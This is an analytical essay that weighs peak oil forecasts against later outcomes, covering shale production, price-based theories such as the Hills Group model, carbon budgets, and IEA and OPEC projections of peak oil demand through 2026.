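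The pandemic crash of 2020 was worse. The American benchmark price briefly fell below zero in April, and companies shut wells that could have gone on producing. Whiting Petroleum, a leading Bakken producer, and Chesapeake Energy, a pioneer of shale gas, both filed for bankruptcy. Hughes's prediction of a peak before 2020 looked correct for about three years, until national output passed its 2019 record in 2023.

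Bankruptcies cost shareholders and lenders a lot of money but did little to reduce oil production. Once a well is drilled, any owner will keep it running as long as sales cover the running costs, and courts usually let bankrupt companies shed debt and keep operating. Investors had in effect subsidised American drivers by funding wells that kept producing after the money was lost.

When prices recovered in 2021, those investors wanted their money back. Companies limited drilling and paid out much of their cash in dividends and share buybacks. Pioneer Natural Resources, a large Permian producer, promised shareholders up to three-quarters of the free cash flow left after its regular dividend. Its chief executive said in early 2022 that not even $200 oil would change its growth plans. ExxonMobil agreed to buy Pioneer in 2023 for about $60 billion, a price that is hard to reconcile with the claim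 that shale was a bubble.

Investors had therefore accepted that companies destroyed value by borrowing to grow as fast as possible, but not that the oil was about to run out. Their caution made it less likely that it would. According to a 2022 Wall Street Journal analysis quoted in Energy Skeptic, many of the largest companies could drill profitable wells for another decade or two if they kept output roughly flat, but would use up their prime sites in just a few years if they returned to growing by 30 percent a year. The early collapse Hughes forecast had depended on companies continuing to drill rapidly until they had no sites left.

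### Claims of a peak in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 some shale executives were sounding like Hughes. Travis Stice, then head of the Permian producer Diamondback Energy, told shareholders in May that American onshore output had probably peaked and would start falling that quarter. He blamed low prices, and added that worsening geology was outweighing improvements in technology. Vicki Hollub of Occidental Petroleum expected a national peak between 2027 and 2030. Both executives had better data than any outside critic and no obvious reason to talk down their industry, although predicting scarce supply can help an oil company's share price.

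Stice was wrong about 2025. The average price of American crude dropped from $77 to $65, companies in the mainland states ran 5 percent fewer rigs, and they brought 1 percent fewer wells into production. National output still rose 3 percent to a record, led by a gain of 0.28 mb/d in the Permian. Rogers had written in 2014 that spending cuts would inevitably reduce production, but by 2025 companies were getting more oil from slightly fewer new wells.

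Output has kept rising in 2026. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecasts an average of 13.8 mb/d, up from a revised 13.7 in 2025, with the Permian at 6.8. The national total is a poor measure of shale, though, because offshore fields in the Gulf supplied 0.2 mb/d of the 0.3 mb/d year-on-year increase in the first half. Higher prices also helped, with American crude averaging $84 a barrel through August. Stice was writing about much cheaper oil, so this year's growth is weak evidence of whether shale could have kept growing at those prices.

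U.S. shale is showing signs of age. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that more than 80 percent of the country's remaining economic drilling sites were in the Permian, so other regions can do little to replace its output. In the Midland, one of the basin's two main areas, the oil price that companies say they need to break even rose from about $61 in 2025 to $69 in 2026. Poorer rock could explain the increase, but so could higher equipment and labor costs.

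Alice Friedemann of Energy Skeptic expects American oil output to peak in 2026. If output falls from 2027 while prices stay well above $69, that will be the first good evidence for the geological argument. If prices fall too, the decline will be much harder to interpret.

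## Moving the crisis from geology to prices

Peak oil advocates at first expected scarcity to push prices ever higher. By the end of 2013 a few were predicting the reverse, and the idea became popular after oil prices collapsed in 2014. These newer theories hold that plenty of oil remains in the ground, but companies can't sell it for enough to cover the cost of extracting it, so output falls for lack of money and the economy declines with it.

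### A bet on $200 oil

In August 2005 oil cost about $65 a barrel. Matthew Simmons, a banker who doubted that Saudi Arabia could pump much more, expected the price to more than triple within five years. He offered the journalist John Tierney a $5,000 bet that oil would average at least $200 over 2010, in 2005 dollars. Tierney, who tells the story in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Economic Optimism?* (2010), admitted knowing little about Saudi oil but accepted, copying the economist Julian Simon, who had won a ten-year bet against the ecologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would not become more expensive. Simon's widow, Rita, put up half of Tierney's stake.

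Oil reached $145 in the summer of 2008, then fell below $50 in the recession. When a Baltimore columnist asked Simmons at the end of that year whether he had second thoughts, he answered, "God, no," and called 2010 "an eternity from now". Oil averaged just under $80 in 2010, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, but the colleagues handling his affairs checked the figures and awarded the $5,000 to Tierney and Rita Simon.

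Simmons deserves credit for naming a price and a date, though he accepted poor terms. Econbrowser's *The PR of PO* pointed out that $5,800 would have bought him an option to buy oil at $70 in December 2010, which would pay $130,000 if the price reached $200. That is a payoff of about 22 to 1, whereas Tierney offered even money. The option would also pay something at any price above $70, so traders must have thought the chance of $200 was well below 1 in 22.

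Steve Andrews, a friend and fellow advocate, called Simmons's wager "a bet too far" but said Simmons was still right that cheap oil had ended. According to Knowledge Problem's *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses*, David Murphy argued at The Oil Drum that such bets assume only depletion will affect the price, and that the economists had been lucky. One year's price is a noisy measure of depletion, but that was equally true in 2005, when Simmons proposed the terms.

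### The most an economy can pay

Steven Kopits, an energy consultant in New York, offered a better explanation in Resilience's *The Tierney-Simmons bet* (2011). He wrote that Simmons had forgotten that the world "cannot consume oil at any price". Once Americans spend more than 4 percent of national income on crude, Kopits argued, they cut back, usually through a recession. He put the limit at $86 a barrel in early 2011. Americans were using about 19 mb/d, or 7 billion barrels a year, which at that price would cost about $600 billion, or 4 percent of an economy worth about $15 trillion.

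On this account, the return to $75 oil did not show that oil was abundant, because Americans had cut their oil use by 10 percent per person and seven million of them had lost their jobs.

Kopits offered Tierney two new wagers, that American oil consumption would be at least 10 percent lower by 2018 and that there would be another oil shock within three years. He was clearly wrong about consumption, which would have had to fall to about 17 mb/d. *World Oil 2018-2050* (Li, 2018) puts it at 19.9 mb/d in 2017. The other wager is hard to score because Kopits didn't define a shock. *The Paradox of Oil* (Alexander, 2015) reports that oil averaged around $110 a barrel from 2011 until mid-2014. American crude was cheaper but still mostly above $86. Americans did use less oil per person until 2012, as Kopits would expect, but they had no recession.

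His price limit also rises when a country uses oil more efficiently. If the country earns the same income with 10 percent less oil, it can pay 11 percent more per barrel before its oil spending reaches 4 percent of that income.

In a 2013 comment at Econbrowser, Kopits described two explanations for falling oil consumption in rich countries. Most analysts thought people there wanted less oil. The peak oil camp held the supply-constrained view that developing countries were outbidding rich ones for a supply that hardly grew, so prices would stay high and rich economies would struggle.

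### A band of $100 to $150

Euan Mearns, a leading writer at The Oil Drum, argued in a 2013 post that oil prices had a floor as well as a ceiling. The post survives in a copy, Colectivo Burbuja's *Three Nails in the Coffin of Peak Oil*. Mearns conceded that production had kept rising, that explorers were still finding tens of billions of barrels, and that Oman had reversed its decline with enhanced recovery. But the new oil was expensive, and he expected prices to stay between $100 and $150 "perhaps for decades" while the world worked through the oil worth producing at those prices.

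James Hamilton, writing at Econbrowser, found this plausible but warned that a major downturn in China would make the price plunge. Official forecasters had made a similar assumption. The IEA's 2008 outlook, as quoted by Fabius Maximus, projected that oil would average $100 until 2015 and rise to $122 by 2030, in 2007 dollars.

The band lasted about a year. The price of Brent, the main international benchmark, fell from $112 in June 2014 to $31 in January 2016 (Prest 2018, *Explanations for the 2014 Oil Price Decline*). Mearns, who made a yearly bet with a friend, had bet on $125 for the end of 2014. "Rarely have we both been so badly wrong," he wrote (Mearns 2014). He then assigned probabilities to three scenarios, which is good forecasting practice, but all three had oil back at around $100 by the end of 2016. It was a little over $50 by then.

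Mearns's own model should have made him doubt the band. In November 2014 he calculated that a drop in demand of only 1 mb/d could explain a fall in the oil price from $110 to below $80. At that rate, an unexpected change in supply or demand of about 1.7 mb/d, less than 2 percent of world output, would move the price from one edge of a $50 band to the other. For the price to stay within the band, supply and demand would have to remain that closely matched for decades.

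Advocates can fairly say that the crash didn't prove oil was abundant. Prest finds that the data fit weakening demand better than they fit the shale boom. *Understanding the Decline in the Price of Oil since June 2014* (2016) reports that more than half of the 2014 price fall was predictable by June, months before OPEC announced that it would not cut production. But Brent did not return to $100 until 2022, and weak demand can't explain seven years of cheaper oil when world consumption reached a record 98.2 mb/d in 2017, by Li's figures.

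### When the floor rises above the ceiling

Gail Tverberg, an actuary who writes the blog Our Finite World, went further. Mearns thought there was a range of prices that both producers and consumers could live with. In Tverberg's theory that range disappears:

1. Companies extract the easy oil first, so each new barrel costs more to produce.
2. Most workers' wages don't keep up.
3. The most that consumers can pay, for fuel and for everything made with it, falls below what producers need.
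4. Companies stop drilling, exporting governments run short of revenue, and output falls while prices are low.

Suppose new oil costs $60 a barrel to produce, the cost rises by 5 percent a year, and buyers can never pay more than $100. The cost passes $100 in the eleventh year, and from then on buyers can't pay enough to cover it.

The first premise held up poorly in the decade after the crash, when the price that American tight oil operators needed fell by more than 40 percent. Peak Oil Barrel's *Is Peak Oil Waiting for Godot?* reproduced Kopits's slides, according to which nearly half the industry needed more than $120 a barrel, and concluded that the peak would come by 2017. But part of the price companies needed when oil was at $110 covered rigs and crews, which are expensive during a boom and get cheaper when oil does.

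The wage premise is more plausible for the United States than for the world. Li reports that oil use per person in China more than quadrupled between 1990 and 2017. Many of the people who bought the extra oil had quickly rising incomes.

The third step treats consumers as a single buyer and oil as having a single cost. In practice, the poorest buyers and the most expensive wells drop out first, and the rest can still agree on a price. Tverberg could accept this, since a smaller volume of trade is the crisis she fears. But output would also fall at low prices if people willingly switched to electric cars. Tverberg's theory is that people give up oil because they are getting poorer, so a long fall in oil use while incomes rose would count heavily against it.

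### The Hills Group's falling ceiling

The boldest price forecast came from the Hills Group, an association of anonymous engineers. According to François-Xavier Chevallerau, a public policy specialist in Brussels, the group's report appeared in December 2013. The group argued that buyers can't pay more for oil than the value of the economic activity its energy makes possible. It reasoned that as production uses a growing share of that energy, less is left for buyers, so the most they can afford to pay must fall. The group estimated that production's share reached half in 2012 and forecast that the maximum price would fall to $11.76 a barrel in 2020.

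The report also said that only 1,760.5 billion barrels could ever be extracted. In *The End of Oil Part 7*, an admirer, cal48koho (2017), read the end date off the group's curve as 2031. His own figures also give 2031, since he thought the world had used 1,290 billion barrels and was using 33 billion a year, so the remaining 470 billion would last about 14 years.

In late 2013 hardly anyone expected oil to become cheap, but within a year it had. Predicting this was an impressive success by Lakatos's standard, and it won the group a following. The model behind the prediction was worthless, however. *On the Thermodynamic Model of Oil Extraction by the Hill's Group* (SK, 2017), a critique by a retired engineering professor, showed that the group's report deleted two terms from an equation because they are zero once a reservoir is empty, although they are not zero while oil is flowing. The report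 then measured the heat of the oil and water coming up the well and ignored the chemical energy released by burning the oil, which is why people want oil.

Several of the sharpest critics belonged to the movement. The Spanish physicist Antonio Turiel wrote that the community had accepted the model uncritically, "a collective error" he had partly shared. Ugo Bardi, a chemist in Florence and a well-known advocate, attributed the report's success to people "believing what one wants to believe".

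Oil briefly fell below that ceiling in the pandemic crash of 2020 but was close to $40 by December, according to Capital as Power's *As We Exhaust Our Oil, It Will Get Cheaper But Less Affordable*. Prices in 2026 have been about seven times the supposed maximum.

### When every price confirms the theory

A 2013 article in The Conversation cited the price of oil as proof that peak oil was still real. Oil had risen from a historical $25 a barrel to $105, and the world used 90 mb/d, so by the article's calculation the peak was costing the world an extra $7.2 billion a day. When oil fell to $50, the same calculation gave only $2.25 billion, and most of the evidence was gone. Yet in March 2015 Alexander, who had argued before the price crash that expensive oil makes economies stagnate, called the new volatility "not actually that surprising".

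When prices rose again, advocates again treated rising prices as a sign of scarce oil. Our Finite World's *The world has a major crude oil problem; expect conflict ahead* (2022) took the price rise after the lockdowns as evidence that "the real problem is tight crude oil supply". That summer Common Dreams (2022) warned of a loop in which expensive energy raises interest rates, higher rates reduce drilling, and less drilling makes energy even more expensive, until an economic crash ends the loop.

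A result can support a theory only if the opposite result would have counted against it. This applies to prices as it did to the doubling of American output. If prices can only be high or low, high prices and low prices can't both confirm peak oil theory.

Adding a middle range changes this. Suppose someone starts by giving the theory a 50 percent chance:

| Price | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
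|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45% | 30% | 60% |
| Middling | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Low | 45% | 30% | 60% |

Both very high and very low prices can support a theory of violent price swings, but only if a period of moderate prices would count heavily against it. Its supporters have to specify in advance which prices are moderate and how long such a period would have to last to count against the theory. American crude averaged $77 in 2024 and $65 in 2025. Those prices look moderate by any standard, and no collapse followed.

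The price extremes are also weaker evidence than the table suggests, because other theories predict them too. A document from the Senate Energy Committee links the size of past price swings to whether a dominant producer was managing supply, and says shale can't fill that role. If so, prices would have become more volatile after OPEC stopped defending them in late 2014, regardless of how much oil was left in the ground.

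Economists sometimes protect their theories in the same way. Hotelling's rule, a standard result, implies that the price of a resource should rise exponentially as people use it up. The Capital as Power essay notes that the real price of oil has shown no trend in 160 years, and fairly criticizes economists for concluding that oil isn't running out when they could drop the rule instead.

The narrower claims do rule things out:

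| Forecast | What it rules out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons, 2005 | A 2010 average below $200 | $71 |
| Mearns, 2013 | Long periods outside $100–150 | Below $100 from late 2014 until 2022 |
| Hills Group, 2013 | Any price above $11.76 from 2020 | $65 in 2025 |
| Kopits, 2011 | Oil spending above 4 percent of income without cutbacks | Americans used less per head until 2012, without a recession |
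| Tverberg | A long fall in oil use while incomes rise | Not yet tested |
| Kopits, 2021 | A plateau in Permian output without $100 oil soon after | Not yet tested |

The last forecast is from Kopits, in a comment under Econbrowser's *Oil Price Futures and Forecasts* (2021). He wrote that oil would return to $100 "within weeks to months" of Permian output levelling off, presumably before 2025. Oil passed $100 in 2022, but this followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Permian output was still growing, so the rise doesn't confirm his forecast. It can be tested properly once Permian output levels off.

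### Oil and the 2008 recession

Advocates have better support for the claim that expensive oil damages economies. Hamilton's 2009 paper *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007–08* argued that earlier shocks came from physical disruptions to supply, whereas the 2007–08 shock came from strong demand and stagnant production. Americans spent less in response, especially on American-made cars. Without those cutbacks, he concluded, the period from the last quarter of 2007 to the third quarter of 2008 would probably not have counted as a recession. This conclusion covers the early part of the slump, when house prices were already falling, and does not attribute the banking crash that followed to oil. The argument also requires only a few years of flat production, which can happen without a peak.

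Hamilton (2008) used the high oil price as evidence of scarcity, but he was careful about how much of the price he attributed to it, and he weakened his claim when the price fell. In June 2008, with oil near its high, he wrote in *Understanding Crude Oil Prices* that the extra value oil has because it is exhaustible "may be an important feature of the most recent data". By November the price had collapsed, and his revised abstract said only that this extra value "could now begin to play a role".

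Two International Monetary Fund working papers from 2012 modelled geology and prices together. *The Future of Oil*, by Jaromir Benes and colleagues, combined a Hubbert-style limit on output with the tendency of higher prices to raise it. Its central forecast was that the real price of oil would nearly double in ten years, with wide margins for error. Despite the war in Ukraine, oil averaged about $100 a barrel in 2022, less than in 2012 even before adjusting for inflation.

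*Oil and the World Economy*, by Michael Kumhof and Dirk Muir, examined how much a permanent loss of oil supply would hurt the economy. Under conventional assumptions, the damage from a modest loss was also modest. Growth could fall sharply if the loss was larger, if oil was very hard to replace in its last remaining uses, or if many technologies could not work without it. The claim that a peak brings collapse depends far more on those assumptions than on the date of the peak.

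Ecologise's *Peak Oil from the Demand Side* describes another model, in which there is a price crisis but production doesn't fall. In one scenario, the price of oil more than doubles between 2020 and 2030, to $160, and reaches almost $500 in 2035 because companies run out of new projects, yet output stays on a plateau. The price would have to rise quickly from its 2026 level to reach $160 by 2030.

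### Whether high prices bring more oil

The standard reply to all these theories is that high prices lead people to find more oil and use less of it. For that reason, Mark Jaccard, an energy economist in British Columbia, calls peak oil a myth "at least for the next decades." Michael Lynch recalls President Carter's 1977 warning that the world needed a new Texas every year or a new Saudi Arabia every three just to stay even. Carter said, "Obviously, this cannot continue," but the industry has kept up that pace ever since.

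In 2011 Kopits calculated that companies had invested $180 billion for each additional 1 mb/d of output between 1995 and 2004, and $1.07 trillion for the same increase between 2005 and 2010. But most investment goes to replacing lost output from declining fields, so dividing all of it by a small net increase will always give an enormous figure. Kopits also wrote that neither high prices nor new technology had reversed the decline in American output that began in 1970, but by 2018 that decline had reversed.

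Mearns (2016) conceded that the economists had "been proven to be correct" about prices, drilling and innovation. He added that between 2008 and 2015, despite record prices, output fell in 27 of the 54 countries and regions he examined. Wars and sanctions explain some of the largest losses, but not those in Britain, Norway and Mexico. High prices raised world output mainly because they raised North American output so much.

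According to Mearns, American companies began drilling shale horizontally in about 2004, but national output didn't start rising until 2009. The price spike and recession that Hamilton studied came in between.

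## From too little oil to too much: climate and peak demand

High prices had brought far more oil to market than peak oil advocates expected, which was bad news for anyone worried about the climate. When George Monbiot gave up on peak oil in July 2012, he wrote that there was enough oil "to fry us all". Other environmentalists came to worry less about running short of oil than about burning too much of it. Some had belonged to the peak oil movement for years and continued to recommend that people use less.

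### The carbon budget

The claim that there is too much fossil fuel starts from a limit on warming. Carbon dioxide lasts so long in the air that eventual warming depends mainly on the total amount emitted, so scientists can convert a temperature limit into a maximum amount of emissions. *Unburnable Carbon* (2011), a report by Carbon Tracker, a London think tank that studies climate change and financial markets, used a budget of 886 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2000 to 2050, which would keep the chance of exceeding 2°C of warming to 20 percent. The world emitted 321 billion tonnes in the first decade, leaving 565 billion. Burning all the proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release 2,795 billion tonnes, about five times as much, so without carbon capture, up to 80 percent of the reserves would have to stay in the ground.

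Bill McKibben, an American environmental writer, made these numbers famous in a Rolling Stone article in July 2012. He then helped lead a campaign for universities and churches to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies.

Most of the excess was coal. According to *Unburnable Carbon*, coal held 65 percent of the carbon in the reserves, oil 22 percent and gas 13 percent. Coal's share comes to about 1,800 billion tonnes and oil's to about 615 billion, so oil alone would slightly exceed the remaining budget. Campbell and Laherrère had long argued that OPEC countries exaggerated their oil reserves. But even if half the world's oil reserves did not exist, the remaining fossil fuels would still hold more than four times the budget.

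By the peak oil advocates' figures, burning the remaining conventional oil would not have exceeded the carbon budget. Campbell and Laherrère estimated in 1998 that about 1,000 billion barrels remained. The world had used roughly a third of that by 2011, and burning the rest, at about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide a barrel, would have released some 290 billion tonnes. Someone who accepted their estimate could still fear for the climate, but mainly because of coal, gas and unconventional oil, whose production they had expected to grow slowly.

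Climate scientists have since revised the budget upward. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, the world would have used up Carbon Tracker's 565 billion by early 2025. But in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimated that the world could emit 900 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and still have an 83 percent chance of staying below 2°C. After six years of emissions, about 660 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2026, more than Carbon Tracker thought was left in 2011. For the same chance of staying below 1.5°C, the budget was 300 billion tonnes, of which about 60 billion remained.

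That is a large revision, but Carbon Tracker's argument depended on the ratio of reserves to budget, which can fall from five to four without changing the conclusion. Its later report, *Unburnable Carbon 2*, put reserves at 2,860 billion tonnes, still more than four times the current 2°C budget. Deffeyes's forecast had no such margin for error because he predicted the exact day of the peak.

The think tank's financial claim is harder to test. The 200 largest listed coal, oil and gas companies owned reserves that would produce 745 billion tonnes of emissions, more than the whole budget. The think tank argued that investors were therefore paying for fuel nobody could burn, and that the companies' shares were a "carbon bubble". This is true only if governments enforce the limit. An investor who expects them not to may be valuing the reserves correctly, and so far that expectation has been more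 accurate. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency's latest outlook has the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming. ExxonMobil's $60 billion purchase of Pioneer could be evidence that there is no bubble or that it is still growing, and the purchase can't settle which because the claim gives no date by which the bubble should burst.

### Leggett's two bubbles

Jeremy Leggett was working on climate change years before July 2012, when he forecast an imminent fall in world oil production. A geologist, he had left university research to campaign on climate for Greenpeace, and his book *The Carbon War* (1999) was about global warming. His book on the oil peak, *Half Gone*, came out in 2005. He became well known for his work on stranded assets, meaning investments that lose their value because the world stops burning fossil fuels, only after the 2012 forecast, but the dates don't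 suggest that he swapped one worry for the other. Carbon Tracker, which he chaired according to the encyclopedia entry *Carbon Tracker Initiative*, published its carbon budget a year before his forecast.

Leggett made the forecast in a reply to Monbiot in the Guardian, which Big Gav's blog post *Monbiot says he was wrong on peak oil* reproduces. A British industry taskforce that Leggett had convened was among many groups expecting "a global descent in oil production by 2015 at the latest". He agreed with Monbiot that there was more than enough oil underground for a climate disaster, but wrote that peak oil was a separate issue because the descent would depend on how fast oil could flow from the fields, not on how much was left in them.

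This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, since a country may own a century's supply of oil and still be unable to pump more next year. But the forecast still failed, because world production of all liquids was still rising in 2015. Leggett also wrote that advocates found it "a laughable prospect" that the world could produce 100 mb/d by 2030, since that would take six new Saudi Arabias. The world was producing about that much by 2024, even excluding biofuels.

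Leggett described the dangers of an oil shortage and of unsellable oil in much the same way. In 2012 he compared unconventional oil to the mortgage-backed securities that had caused the financial crisis, saying that the industry had misjudged what its assets were worth and was ignoring whistleblowers. Carbon Tracker also accused the industry and its investors of misjudging what their assets were worth, but because companies wouldn't be allowed to sell their oil rather than because they couldn't extract it fast enough. It would be difficult for both to happen at once, because a severe shortage would make any oil that companies could still pump much more valuable. The failure of the 2015 forecast therefore slightly strengthened the argument about stranded assets, which Leggett had been making all along.

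### Was climate there before shale?

The Post Carbon Institute, where Richard Heinberg works, dates from 2003. Its name fits concern about either oil depletion or climate change, but its early emphasis was on depletion. Cooper (2006), in *Peak Experience*, introduced an interview with Heinberg by explaining that concern about the peak was growing because worldwide shortages would follow it. Heinberg's book that year, *The Oil Depletion Protocol*, had the subtitle *A Plan to Avert Wars, Terrorism and Economic Collapse*, which doesn't mention the climate. Under the plan, which Colin Campbell had designed, countries would cut their oil imports and production each year in step with depletion.

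Heinberg's next book, *Peak Everything* (2007), had a chapter on bringing peak oil and climate activists together. American oil production was still near its low then, so he can't have taken up climate change to cope with the shale boom.

Heinberg changed how much weight he gave to each danger. In *Seven Questions and Answers for a New Generation*, Heinberg (2025) ranks either climate change or pollution by plastics and chemicals as humanity's biggest problem, and describes peak oil as a shorter-term one. He also says peak oil won't solve climate change. The institute has broadened its focus in the same way. Its website, Resilience, covers the economy, the environment, food and water, and society as well as energy, and has carried a summary of Carbon Tracker's *Unburnable Carbon*.

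Others in the movement had treated climate change as a rival to their own cause. In a 2012 post that Big Gav also reproduces, Ugo Bardi complained that "a typical controversy" at the conferences of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil was whether peak oil would save the world from global warming. Some members thought the official climate models must be wrong because they assumed more fuel than existed. Bardi called this a delusion. He noted that oil was only one source of emissions and that carbon dioxide had kept rising through several years of flat crude production. An early peak might even make things worse by driving people to coal and tar sands.

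Climate came first for Leggett, while for Heinberg it grew from a minor concern into the main one. Many advocates never accepted it as a concern at all. It would therefore be unfair to accuse the whole movement of inventing a new danger when the predicted oil shortage did not occur.

The advice to use less hardly changed. In *Managing energy descent means using less, not just building more* (Casal Lodeiro 2026), an interview for the twentieth anniversary of *The Oil Depletion Protocol*, Heinberg's main answer to both energy and climate problems is to use less. Two different dangers can reasonably call for the same precaution, but the case for it should weaken when one of them recedes. Levi describes this happening in Europe in *Why Peak Oil Might Matter*. Analysts there told him that fear of peak oil had pushed governments to diversify their energy supplies and use energy more efficiently,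 and they worried that interest in such policies was fading now that shale had made the fear less believable. Levi thought many of the policies were good but had been adopted for a bad reason.

Some remedies for an oil shortage, however, conflicted with climate goals. Robert Hirsch's 2005 report for the US Department of Energy considered making liquid fuel from coal and developing more heavy oil. Both are sensible precautions against a shortage, but they are among the worst options for the climate.

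### How peak demand differs from peak supply

Peak demand is the point after which the world's oil use falls because people want less of it. Apart from changes in storage, the world uses all the oil it produces, so a peak in demand is also a peak in production. A graph of output would look much the same whether falling demand or limited supply caused the peak, but prices would probably be very different.

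Suppose that when oil costs P dollars a barrel, buyers want 120 − 0.2P million barrels a day (mb/d) and producers offer 80 + 0.2P. The two amounts are equal at $100 a barrel, when output is 100 mb/d. Now suppose depletion cuts what producers offer by 10 mb/d at every price. Output falls to 95 mb/d and the price rises to $125. If electric cars instead cut what buyers want by 10 mb/d at every price, output also falls to 95 mb/d, but the price drops to $75.

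The International Energy Agency's scenarios follow the same pattern. According to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025), oil costs $106 a barrel in 2050 in the scenario where demand keeps growing, and $25 in the one where the world cuts its net emissions to zero by then. People who are getting poorer also buy less oil, as Tverberg expects, so a low price isn't proof of peak demand, and it helps to look at incomes too.

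| | Peak supply | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Producers can't deliver more at a price buyers will pay | Buyers switch to something else or need less |
| Likely price as output falls | High | Low |
| Who suffers most | Drivers and importing countries | Exporting countries and owners of expensive fields |
| Sensible policy | Develop substitutes, perhaps including more oil | Avoid oil projects that take decades to pay off |

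Expensive oil makes electric cars more attractive, so scarcity might also start a fall in demand that continues after the scarcity ends.

### Forecasts of peak demand

Banks and oil companies were forecasting peak demand well before the IEA did. In 2009 Deutsche Bank expected world demand to peak in about 2016, after one last price spike pushed drivers towards hybrid and electric cars. Citigroup argued in 2013 that growth could end by about 2020 as vehicles became more efficient and natural gas replaced oil. In 2020, during the pandemic, BP published three scenarios, and in two of them demand never returned to its 2019 level. Actual demand returned to that level in 2023.

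In the same year, the IEA first projected that, under governments' stated policies, demand for each of coal, oil and gas would peak before 2030. Its 2024 outlook repeated the projection. The IEA attributed the peaks to clean energy, which it expected to meet virtually all growth in global energy demand up to 2035. It also expected nearly half of new cars to be electric by 2030.

The 2025 outlook brought back the "current policies" scenario, which the agency had dropped after 2019. It counts only measures already in force, and in it oil demand grows from 100 mb/d in 2024 to 105 in 2035 and 113 in 2050. Under stated policies, which include firm plans that governments haven't yet carried out, demand still peaks at 102 mb/d around 2030. The agency insisted that the revived scenario was not a forecast. AGSI, an institute that studies the Gulf states, wrote that the agency had revived it under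 pressure from Washington, where the Trump administration considered the agency hostile to fossil fuels. *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, from the American think tank NCEA, welcomed the scenario's return. NCEA had complained that every scenario in the 2024 outlook assumed countries would meet their energy transition goals, and that none described the world's actual path.

Both accounts may be true. Political pressure is a bad reason to publish a scenario, but it was reasonable to ask what would happen if governments didn't keep their promises.

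The IEA's November 2026 outlook changed its main scenarios little, according to Evans, although the Iran war had disrupted oil supplies more than any earlier event. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* puts demand in the stated-policies scenario at just over 101 mb/d in 2035. The IEA also added a case in which governments respond to the war by electrifying faster. In that case, demand falls to 97 mb/d in 2035 and 85 mb/d in 2050, with electric vehicles displacing more than 11 mb/d.

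The figure for 2035 under stated policies has risen. S&P Global reports that the 2025 estimate was 1.3 mb/d above the previous year's, so the last three outlooks have given about 99, 100 and 101 mb/d. The changes are small, but they have all been in the same direction, and a forecaster who expects to raise the figure again next year should raise it now.

It is too early to say that the forecast of a peak by 2030 was wrong. Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID* (2026) reports that the IEA expects oil demand to average 103.5 mb/d in 2026, down about 1 percent. The agency expects demand to recover in 2027. The 2026 figure is higher than the 102 mb/d peak in its 2025 outlook, but the two are not directly comparable because the IEA's monthly reports count biofuels and its long-term oil figures leave them out.

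### OPEC sees no peak

OPEC expects oil demand to keep growing until at least 2050. It forecasts a rise from 105.1 mb/d in 2025 to 113.3 in 2030 (MarineLink, *OPEC Maintains Robust Oil Growth Forecast Over Next Four Years*, 2026), then to 121.7 in 2040 and 124.1 in 2050 (Novruz, *OPEC*, 2026). Between 2025 and 2050, it expects demand to grow by almost 27 mb/d outside the rich countries and fall by almost 8 within them. It expects the largest increases to come from road transport, petrochemicals and aviation.

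OPEC counts more liquids than the IEA does in its outlook, so it is safer to compare growth than levels. OPEC's forecast implies that demand will grow by 18 percent between 2025 and 2050. The IEA's 2025 outlook projects that demand will rise by 13 percent between 2024 and 2050 under current policies, and fall by 3 percent under stated policies. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what governments will do. OPEC argues that governments now care more about secure and affordable energy and have been weakening or reversing their climate policies. The IEA agrees that governments want security, but expects many of them to seek it by replacing imported oil with electricity produced at home.

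OPEC's members depend on oil for much of their income, and forecasts of strong demand encourage investment in their industry, which is a reason to treat OPEC's forecasts with caution. But its scepticism about an early peak has been more accurate so far than BP's two scenarios. Its forecast of 113.3 mb/d in 2030 will be a good test. If demand falls by 1 percent in 2026, as the IEA expects, it will have to grow by more than 2 mb/d in each of the next four years to reach that level.

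### Is peak demand just peak oil renamed?

Some critics think that peak demand is the old theory under a new name. *Peak Oil By Any Other Name* (2026), a guest post on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, makes this accusation in its title, and its summary objects to "technocratic control over consumption". The two theories are similar in that forecasters of both announced that growth was about to end, and growth continued past several of the dates. Both forecasts also support policies that environmentalists wanted anyway.

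But peak oil advocates relied on discoveries, reserves and the decline of old fields, while forecasters of peak demand look mainly at what people are buying. Heinberg notes that a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide in 2024 were electric, though only about 4 percent of cars on the road were. In the IEA's stated-policies scenario, 90 percent of the cars sold in China are electric by 2035, and Chinese oil demand falls by 1 mb/d from its 2024 level. If Chinese drivers went back to gasoline, that would count heavily against a forecast of peak demand but would not change how much oil is in the ground. The forecasters are mostly different too. The IEA and BP had not been part of the peak oil movement, and many advocates had spent years attacking the IEA as too optimistic about supply.

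Better evidence doesn't excuse the missed dates. The IEA can say that its scenarios describe what would follow from certain policies, and that governments have since changed those policies. This is the defence Tetlock describes, that the forecast's conditions never held, and it is stronger than usual here because the agency stated the conditions beforehand. It is weaker for the 2023 Financial Times article in which the agency's director, Fatih Birol, said that demand for fossil fuels would peak this decade, because most readers probably took that as a prediction.

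The accusation of renaming is stronger against Heinberg's new definition. In 2025 he defined peak oil as the maximum rate of extraction before an inevitable decline "due to either depletion of the resource or falling demand". Resilience's *Peak Oil for Gen Z* reprinted the essay with the same definition in August 2026. The definition accurately describes a graph. In the electric car example, output fell to 95 mb/d from either cause, and both cases would count as peak oil under his definition. But he then says that peak oil could mean the end of economies based on growth, which follows much more naturally from a shortage than from falling demand.

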